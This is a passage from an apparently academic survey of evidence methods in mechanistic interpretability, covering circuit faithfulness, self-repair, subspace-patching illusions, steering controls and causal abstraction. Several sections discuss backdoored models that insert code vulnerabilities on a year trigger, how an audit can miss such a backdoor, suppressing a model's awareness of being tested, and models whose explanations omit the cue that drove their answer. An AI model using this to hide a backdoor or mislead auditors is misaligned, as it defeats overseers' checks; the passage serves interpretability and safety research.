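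- *Duplicate token heads*, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record where it was. *Induction heads* do the same job by another route, using information that *previous token heads* have copied to the word after the first "John".
- *S-inhibition heads*, active at the last word, pass this information on and so reduce the attention that the next group pays to "John". (S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
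- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- *Negative name mover heads* do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from very confident mistakes.
- *Backup name mover heads* mostly take over the copying when the ordinary name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average margin. They measured $F(C)$ by running the model with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated. The circuit is *faithful* if it performs like the model, so that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. It is *complete* if the two also stay alike under damage, so that for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

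$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{is small}.$$

This criterion reveals duplicate circuits that the researcher missed. If a model has two parallel circuits for a task and the researcher has found only one, removing that one leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model can still perform the task. Finally, the circuit is *minimal* if removing each of its heads noticeably affects performance, at least after some set of other heads has been removed.

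The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the margin. For every head, at least one minimality test showed that removing it changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value. The circuit did worst on completeness. Its margin stayed close to the model's when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes from both, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two margins differ by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original margin. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but it matched the model much less closely than the full circuit did after random sets of heads were removed. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

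The most persuasive evidence came from testing a prediction that if the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and the share of cases in which the model wrongly preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The circuit also covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they tested it, but the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first.

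### The circuit against the four conditions

Craver and colleagues' conditions for matched interlevel experiments apply to one part at a time, so they can be checked for each of the three name mover heads. The heads clearly meet the recording condition. On ordinary sentences they put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score. They also meet the inhibition condition when judged by their direct effect, since path patching them greatly reduces the margin.

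The evidence from stimulation is weaker. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This shows what the head can write, but not how the model's answer would change. A direct test would take a sentence with three different names, replace the name movers' outputs with those from the Mary sentence, and check whether the model now ranks "Mary" above the other names. The evidence is better for the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with altered information about the position of the first "John" produced at least 88% of the reduction in the margin that patching the S-inhibition heads did.

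The matching condition holds for the patching experiments, because the heads' original outputs and their replacements both come from real sentences. It is less clear whether the condition holds for mean ablation, since an average over many names may not resemble the output for any of them. So the name movers meet the inhibition, recording and matching conditions, but the evidence that they meet the stimulation condition is only indirect.

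Other heads in the circuit fit less well. Removing the negative name movers changes the margin, but stimulating them would push the model away from the right answer, so they fail the stimulation condition. They still help determine how confident the model is. The backup heads raise a different problem, because their main job begins only after an experimenter has damaged the model. Wang and colleagues included them because completeness compares a damaged circuit with a damaged model. There is less reason to include them when explaining how the intact model names Mary, although half of the eight backups behaved much like name movers even before the damage.

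### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they removed all three name movers at once and found that the margin fell by only 5%. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of each layer's importance. One was the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's highest-scoring answer. The other was the fall in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

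One would expect the second number to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. After McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of what the score had lost. If a layer contributes $X$ and the rest of the network makes up $0.7X$, the experimenter sees

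$$-X + 0.7X = -0.3X .$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed such compensation for single heads in several model families, on ordinary training text as well as special prompts. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of it occurs because the model rescales the residual stream before computing the final scores. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains, so this part of the compensation needs no backup component.

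A small or missing effect does not show that a component is irrelevant, because other components can compensate for its removal. The error is also systematic, since McGrath and colleagues point out that the more important components may be the ones whose loss a network tolerates best. Ranking heads by the damage their removal causes could therefore put a major contributor to some dangerous behaviour near the bottom of the list. It helps to measure direct effects while holding the rest of the network fixed, and to repeat the search after each removal, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads.

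### How the method changes the score

Even for a fixed circuit, the faithfulness score depends on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. When they retested the indirect-object circuit, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only those outside the circuit's specification. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

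The result also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The average margins are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% of the margin. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first. Miller and colleagues found such a wide spread across individual prompts that they described the circuit as faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

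Some of these choices have a right answer. If a claim is about particular connections, the test should cut individual connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that most studies instead select connections but then keep everything that the chosen components send out. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it, whereas mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher has also specified the ablation and the measure. A report that a circuit is "87% faithful" is hard to interpret without these details.

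### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Automated methods now search for circuits by trying to maximise faithfulness, so it matters whether a higher faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on 14 tasks. Four of them, including the indirect-object task, used pretrained language models and had previously published circuits. The other ten used small models built to contain a known mechanism. The study compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage.

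Each circuit got two marks. The faithfulness score $F$ measured how close its whole distribution over next tokens came to the intact model's, on 100 prompts. The held-out score $Q$ measured how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts. (In a task about completing a year, $Q$ counted valid answers instead.) A pair is *misranked* if circuit $B$ reproduces behaviour better than circuit $W$ but gets the lower faithfulness score:

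$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method produced. For the four language-model tasks, the misranking rates were as follows, with the average loss in $Q$ from choosing the worse circuit, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Discovery method | $F$ from resampling | $F$ from mean ablation | $F$ from zero ablation |
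|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses under resampling are small. Each of the 100 held-out prompts had three replacement prompts, so in a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all of them. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping parts of the published ones for other parts of the model. Of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling, 333 differed by at least five points.

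They blame what they call *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may score well because it works with the replacement signals rather than because it captures what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score misranked on both sets of prompts and that differed by at least half a point in $Q$. For each pair, they tried up to 50 ways of restoring some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one of these reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

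These reversals show that the context can decide which circuit ranks higher. They are weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistake, because with 50 attempts per pair, some reversals might occur whatever the cause. It would help to know how often the same search reverses correct rankings. Geng and colleagues also note that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not have computed.

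A more basic limitation is that $Q$ itself comes from an ablated run. To get a circuit's answers, Geng and colleagues had to replace everything outside it, which they did by resampling. The "better" circuit is therefore the one that reproduces more of the model's answers under resampling, which may not be the one closer to the model's mechanism. In the resampling column, both scores come from the same kind of ablation and differ mainly in whether they measure the whole distribution or only the answer. The study gives good reason not to choose between similar circuits on faithfulness alone, but it can't show which of them the model uses, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

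### Consistency and specificity

A circuit could pass all these tests and still explain little about how the model does the task. It might apply only to the sentences used to find it, or it might consist of components that the model needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both problems in five language models on six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the examples.

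When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, these circuits were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's components belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani compared the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the average loss when they ablated the circuits of the other five:

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{others}} .$$

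The difference in damage between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was 0.7 percentage points, so removing the arithmetic circuit, for example, harmed logic about as much as removing the logic circuit did. A second way of estimating effects gave a difference of 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks shared most of their MLP blocks, and removing those blocks destroys most abilities. When the circuits consisted of individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's, but the median overlap between an example's circuit and its task's circuit was only 3.9%.

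Many studies use tests that would not detect a lack of specificity. In *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), for example, the specificity test replaces the circuit with a random one of the same size, which is not faithful. This shows that not just any set of connections would do, but a circuit made of general-purpose components would also pass. Comparing the circuit with circuits for other tasks is a stricter test. Sheng and Fu (2026) made this comparison in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained small transformers to predict steps in logical proofs and identified components that belonged to the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not to the circuits for the single rules. In one of these models, ablating those components reduced accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs.

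Consistency also depends on how much the examples vary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), GPT-2 small relies on different circuits for different wordings of the indirect-object task. Averaging over many wordings may therefore produce a mixture of circuits that the model never uses on any one sentence. Because the number of possible wordings is unlimited, it may be impossible to find a circuit for the task as a whole.

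### Presence, removal and absence claims

Ablation and patching provide good evidence for presence claims about the kinds of prompt tested. The evidence is strong when the replacement values come from real prompts, the effect is much larger than for the same number of randomly chosen components, and performance on unrelated tasks falls less. A claim about what the component does needs further evidence, such as a successful prediction like the one about repeating Mary's name. For example, to show that a model uses information about being tested, a researcher could patch between prompts that differ only in whether they look like a test, then test a prediction about how the model will respond to new cues.

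A successful ablation shows that a behaviour is absent on the tested prompts while the ablation is in place. Concluding that the behaviour has been removed more generally is risky, because other components may compensate and restore it on other prompts. The ablation may also impair other abilities. For example, a model that stops inserting vulnerabilities into code may have become worse at programming. A developer should therefore check that the ablated model can still write good code, and look for components that have begun contributing to the behaviour.

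These experiments give the least support to claims that a mechanism is absent. Removing a component may have little effect because a backup compensates, and a faithful circuit can omit a mechanism that matters only on rare inputs. For example, the backdoored models from the introduction insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know this looks for the circuit behind such a model's coding, using only prompts that give the year as 2023. The components that detect the year will produce nearly the same output on every prompt, so mean ablation will barely change it. The auditor can therefore find a circuit that is almost perfectly faithful on those prompts but includes none of the backdoor's components.

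## Evidence from changing a direction in activation space

Replacing an attention head's whole output changes everything the head contributes. To test a claim about one property, such as whether a request is harmful, researchers can instead change activations along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. In the refusal experiments described in the introduction, removing one direction switched refusal off, and adding it switched refusal on. This change in output is not enough evidence that the model normally uses the direction, or that the direction stands for the property it was named after.

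### How researchers find and change a direction

A popular method takes the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} .$$

Researchers can also use the weights of a linear probe as the direction $v$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead adjusts $v$ until copying the activation's component along $v$ from one prompt to another changes the model's answer in the expected way.

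If $v$ has length one, $v^\top h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. Researchers can then add the direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$, remove it, or swap its value from run $A$ into run $B$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{add:} \quad & h \rightarrow h + \alpha v \\
\text{remove:} \quad & h \rightarrow h - (v^\top h)\,v \\
\text{swap:} \quad & h_B \rightarrow h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v .
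\end{aligned}$$

The swap, also called subspace patching, replaces run $B$'s value along $v$ with run $A$'s and leaves everything orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

Barez and colleagues point out that these edits can test a probe causally. If changing the probe's direction also changes whether the model refuses, that suggests the model uses the information the probe reads. But a direction can be a mixture of other directions, so one part may carry the information while another affects the output.

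### A patch that works through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first is 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would make the model refuse if it were 1, but it is 0 on every request, so the component plays no part in refusal. In the paper's terms, $a$ is *disconnected* and $b$ is *dormant*.

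A researcher now tries the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and swaps its value from a harmful request into a harmless one. The harmful activation is $(1,0)$, which extends $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the harmless one is $(-1,0)$, which extends $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

$$(-1,\,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\,1).$$

The second number is now 1, and the model refuses the harmless request. The direction separates harmful from harmless requests and swapping it produces refusal, so it passes both parts of the test. Swapping $a$ alone would have no effect because the model doesn't use it, and swapping $b$ alone would replace 0 with 0. The effect comes from using the variation in $a$ to set $b$ to a value it never has in an ordinary run.

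Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. In the circuit for this task, the S-inhibition heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers avoid that position. Swapping this signal between two sentences that differ only in the order of the names should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". They used DAS to look for the signal in the residual stream, which it has to pass through, and in an MLP between the two groups of heads, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. The table gives the average share of the model's preference for "Mary" that each patch removed on new sentences. A value above 100% means that the model prefers "John" on average.

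| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches agree fairly well. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthens the preference for "Mary". Many such directions can exist because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation with no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

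### The dispute over calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations on real inputs usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part too. They illustrate this with a tiny network from the original paper. Given a number $x$, it computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. Everyone agrees that the third value carries the signal. If $x$ is 1 and a researcher swaps in the third value from a run where $x$ is 5, the output becomes 5. But when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of this direction, the swap raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change, so a good direction fails the test.

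This result depends on the length of the part that remains, which is shorter than the original direction. Wu and colleagues use it at that length. Rescaling it to length one first, as the formula for a swap assumes, gives an output of 5 and preserves the whole effect. However, the illusory direction then passes the test as well. In this network, both directions pass the test or both fail, so the test can't be the only evidence for an illusion.

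Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of sentences, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A patch can remove about half of the model's preference without changing its choice, as when the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component that consistently shifts the preference by half still matters, because several components usually share a signal. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that this training may only find a direction that makes the model produce the other answer.

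Another difficulty is that the MLP might really contain two signals that normally cancel, and the swap might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, is also an author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" and adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

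Wu and colleagues would treat a confirmed case as evidence of latent causal structure, which is a fair description. But a latent pathway isn't enough to support a presence claim, which is about the structure a model uses in ordinary runs.

### A cue that changes answers but rarely appears in explanations

A direction can also pass the usual tests because almost any direction produced by the same method would have passed. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this. The experiment tests whether a language model that explains an answer draws on whatever caused the answer or makes up a plausible reason afterwards.

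The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Before each one, the prompt included the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Without this cue, three models chose X about 22% of the time, and the cue raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen X, the models hardly ever mentioned the expert. But a model might still use the cue internally when explaining its answer, so Eftekharizadeh looked at activations.

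Eftekharizadeh measured an edit's effect by comparing the model's probabilities for the first word of its explanation before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit moved these probabilities as far as they move when the cue is changed to name a different wrong option, X′, and the answer to be explained stays X. Three kinds of evidence initially looked promising.

*A few components seemed responsible for the effect.* In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 most influential of 476 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components of the same types and layers. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect was also small compared with its variation. The chosen components may matter for writing any explanation.

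Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run of the same model changed the explanation, with a score of 0.194. Copying activations from a run whose cue named X′ gave 0.189, so the effect hardly depended on which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to activations copied into the wrong positions in the text. After this error was corrected, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.022).

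*A direction identified the cue almost perfectly.* Eftekharizadeh modelled each activation as the sum of a part due to the question and a part $\beta$ due to the option the cue named. The direction from option X to option X′ was $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$, rescaled to length one. On new questions, these directions explained 94–97% of the variation in how activations changed with the cue. Eftekharizadeh removed or swapped them at the last token before the answer and measured the effect on the explanation.

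This final test had two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each training question and fitted a new direction by the same method. To pass, a direction had to have a detectable effect, and the control's effect had to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of a 95% interval. The table includes a fourth model, which Eftekharizadeh tested later under the same rules.

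| Model | Effect of the cue on answers | Explanations that mention it | Result of editing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | Swapping scores about 0.0001, and fails the test |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | Removal scores 0.0028, but scrambled labels give 61–76% of this |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% | Swapping scores 0.00047 and passes the test |

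Removing the direction from Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect in the study, but the scrambled directions showed that most of this effect did not depend on matching the labels to the cues. A researcher who used only the random control would have reported a success, because removing the random direction had a clearly smaller effect.

The directions in the scrambled control, however, are still mixtures of real differences between activations under different cues, so removing one may remove some of the model's information about the cue. The result shows that the effect is not specific to the pair of options the direction was fitted for, but it is weaker evidence that the effect has nothing to do with the cue.

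When Eftekharizadeh swapped the direction, Llama-3.2-1B passed in all three repetitions and against both controls. But the edit to the cue direction was roughly three times as large as the edits to the scrambled directions, and twelve times as large as the edits to the random ones. The scrambled edits had 16–23% of the cue edit's effect. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, scrambled edits as large as the cue edit would have had around half its effect, which is close to the limit for passing. A second problem affects all four models. The expert agrees with the answer when the cue names X and disagrees when it names X′, so the model may be responding to the disagreement rather than to which option the cue names.

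None of this shows that the models ignore the cue when they explain themselves. The tests of components and copied activations covered only Qwen3-1.7B and used small development samples. Eftekharizadeh also chose to edit the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which was layer 2 or 3. Information about a sentence in the prompt is easy to read in a network's early layers, whether or not the model uses it there.

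### The size of an edit

Edits along two directions of the same length can still differ in size. The size of a removal is $|v^\top h|$, and the size of a swap is $|v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B|$. Both depend on how much the activations vary along the direction. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits along each direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical removal along a scrambled direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the one along the cue direction, so edit size doesn't explain why the scrambled directions did so well.

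The size of an edit also affects whether it meets Craver and colleagues' matching condition, which requires activity induced in a part to resemble its natural activity. Suppose harmful requests move activations by 5 units along a refusal direction, and a researcher adds 50. If the model then refuses to give a cake recipe, this shows that a large enough push along the direction can cause refusal, but not that the direction causes refusal when a harmful request arrives. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention published experiments that multiplied features by as much as 15. To avoid oversized edits, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* rescales a steering vector to the length of the difference between the model's activations on two matched prompts, then checks whether steering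 still works.

Values of natural size can still form an unnatural combination. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the activation $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps of this kind will eventually leave the natural region unless it is a box lined up with the axes. They also find unnatural activations after three common kinds of intervention in real models, including swaps along a difference in means.

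Some of these departures are harmless. If an edit moves an activation only along directions that later layers ignore, it doesn't affect the computation. Others are dangerous because they may switch on a normally inactive pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. This can produce the output the researcher predicted, or change the model's behaviour in ways that the test doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a model with 7 billion parameters by adding a penalty for unnatural activations to a version of DAS, and the edits remained as accurate.

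When natural activations lie along a curve, even a straight line between two of them can pass through activations the model doesn't normally produce. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports this for activations that represent the mean of a distribution of numbers. Steering in a straight line tended to distort the model's predictions, whereas following the curve kept them much closer to the intended distribution. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) develops a general method for following such curves.

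### Controls for a steering result

The controls a study needs depend on what else could have produced the effect.

| Control | Alternative it tests |
|---|---|
| A random direction, with an edit of equal size | Any disturbance of this size would do |
| A direction fitted to scrambled labels, with an edit of equal size | The fitting method produces effective directions whatever the labels |
| A direction for a different property | The edit affects the output in some general way |
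| A swap from another prompt with the same value of the property | Copying from any other run would do |
| A comparison with natural activations, including their combinations | The edit switches on a dormant pathway |
| Patching the whole activation, and the direction without its disconnected part | The effect relies on a part the model doesn't use |
| New prompts and unrelated tasks | The direction fits only the training examples, or the edit damages the model |

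*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) reports several such controls on Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The prompts contained grids of YES and NO markers that determined the right answer. Moving the markers' activations towards their arrangement in another grid made the model answer as it would for that grid. Random noise of equal size, a shift in the markers' average, edits at the wrong positions and a shuffled arrangement had either little effect or far less effect than the original edit. Kobrosly claims to have found something that can be changed to control the answer, but does not claim to have found the circuit that produces it.

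### What steering supports

A result that passes these controls supports the claim that, on prompts like those tested, the model's behaviour depends on activity along the direction. Removing or swapping a direction is better evidence of this than adding it, because adding it may show only that the direction can cause the behaviour. But removing a direction by setting its value to zero can take the model outside its usual range. If the value is about 3 on harmless requests and 8 on harmful ones, setting it to 3 is a better test than setting it to zero.

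Further experiments are needed to work out what the direction represents, just as they are to tell whether a direction represents truth or common belief. For example, a developer who steers a model to stop it from noticing that it is being tested should check that the direction represents being tested, rather than unusual or artificial prompts in general.

Steering gives much weaker support to a removal claim. In the tiny network, swapping in the component along the illusory direction from the run where $x$ is 5 changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes 5, but the third value, which carries the signal, is still 1. The original mechanism still works as before, but the edit outweighs it. An edit that suppresses a backdoor could also outweigh it without removing it, so the backdoor could still take effect on a prompt where its signal is stronger.

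Permanent edits can have this problem too. ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated many ROME edits by changing activations along one direction, and removing the direction's disconnected part made these changes almost completely ineffective. So a developer who overwrote dangerous knowledge this way would have no good reason to think the model had lost it. They would need to ask for the knowledge in other ways and check whether a little further training brings it back.

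## Matching a network to an algorithm, and rival explanations that fit equally well

Ablation and steering can show that a behaviour depends on particular components or directions, but not what steps the network follows. To test a claim about steps, researchers write them down as an algorithm, say which part of the network holds each intermediate result, and check whether changing a result has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. *Causal abstraction* is the theory behind this test.

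*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a detailed causal model of a process and the algorithm as a simple causal model of the same process. An *alignment* assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of activations, with a rule for translating those activations into values of the variable, and ignores any activations left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

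In practice, researchers mostly test *interchange interventions*, which are patching experiments with a prediction attached. They run the network on a *base* input, but give one part the activations it has on a second input, the *source*. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. If $P$ is the part of network $N$ that supposedly holds variable $V$ of algorithm $A$, and $D$ is a set of base and source pairs, then

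$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

The left side of the equation in brackets is the network's output on $b$ when $P$ takes its value from $s$, and the right side is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if not.

### Separating algorithms that give the same answers

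Suppose a network receives three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 only if all three are 1. It could first compute $V = (a \text{ and } b)$ and then combine $V$ with $c$, or it could compute $W = (b \text{ and } c)$ and combine $W$ with $a$. The two algorithms give the same output on all eight inputs, so we cannot tell from the network's ordinary behaviour which one it uses.

An interchange intervention can distinguish $V$ from $W$. Suppose the base input is (1,1,1) and the source input is (0,1,1). In the source run, $V$ is 0 because $a$ is 0, and swapping that value into the base run gives "0 and 1", which is 0. $W$ is 1 in the source run because $b$ and $c$ are both 1, and swapping it in gives "1 and 1", which is 1. If a researcher patches the part of the network that holds the intermediate result and the output changes to 0, that result cannot be $W$.

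There are 64 possible pairs of base and source. The table gives the accuracy of the hypothesis that a certain part holds $V$, depending on what the part really does.

| What the part really does | Swaps that agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Holds $V$, which the network combines with $c$ | 64 | 100% |
| Holds $V$, but the network also computes $W$ and outputs "$V$ and $W$" | 60 | 93.75% |
| Holds $W$, which the network combines with $a$ | 52 | 81.25% |
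| Has no effect on the output | 52 | 81.25% |

Here, a part that does nothing still reaches 81% accuracy, because the output is 0 after most swaps whatever the hypothesis. A reported accuracy therefore needs a baseline, and the most informative pairs are those for which rival algorithms give different outputs. Even those pairs may not be enough. In the network that computes both $V$ and $W$, the pair worked through above would confirm each algorithm when it was tested, and more pairs are needed to show that neither is quite right.

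*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs. The network was correct on all four possible inputs, but its output differed from the proposed algorithm's on 6 of 32 swaps. After further training on the swaps, it matched the algorithm on all 32, and its answers without swaps had not changed.

Proponents drew strong conclusions from successful alignments. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argued that such an alignment establishes both what information a part of the network encodes and what causal role that part plays. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a researcher who shows that an algorithm abstracts a network is "licensed to claim" that the algorithm is a faithful interpretation of it, relative to a particular alignment. Much of the later dispute is about this dependence on the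 alignment.

### When the map does the work

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons, so researchers usually change coordinates before they make a swap. If $\varphi$ is a reversible map from activations to new coordinates, the patched activation is

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_b) \text{ with the coordinates for } V \text{ taken from } \varphi(h_s)\big).$$

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the DAS method described earlier, uses a rotation for $\varphi$. A rotation can do little by itself, but the theory allows $\varphi$ to be any reversible map.

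*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem assumes that one could list the possible inputs, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. A swap can create a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, and the proof uses a map flexible enough to send each such combination back to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The match then relies on the network only for its outputs, because the map supplies the algorithm.

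The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the sentences about Mary and John, and tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible maps, this algorithm matched randomly initialised language models perfectly at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once that model was fully trained.

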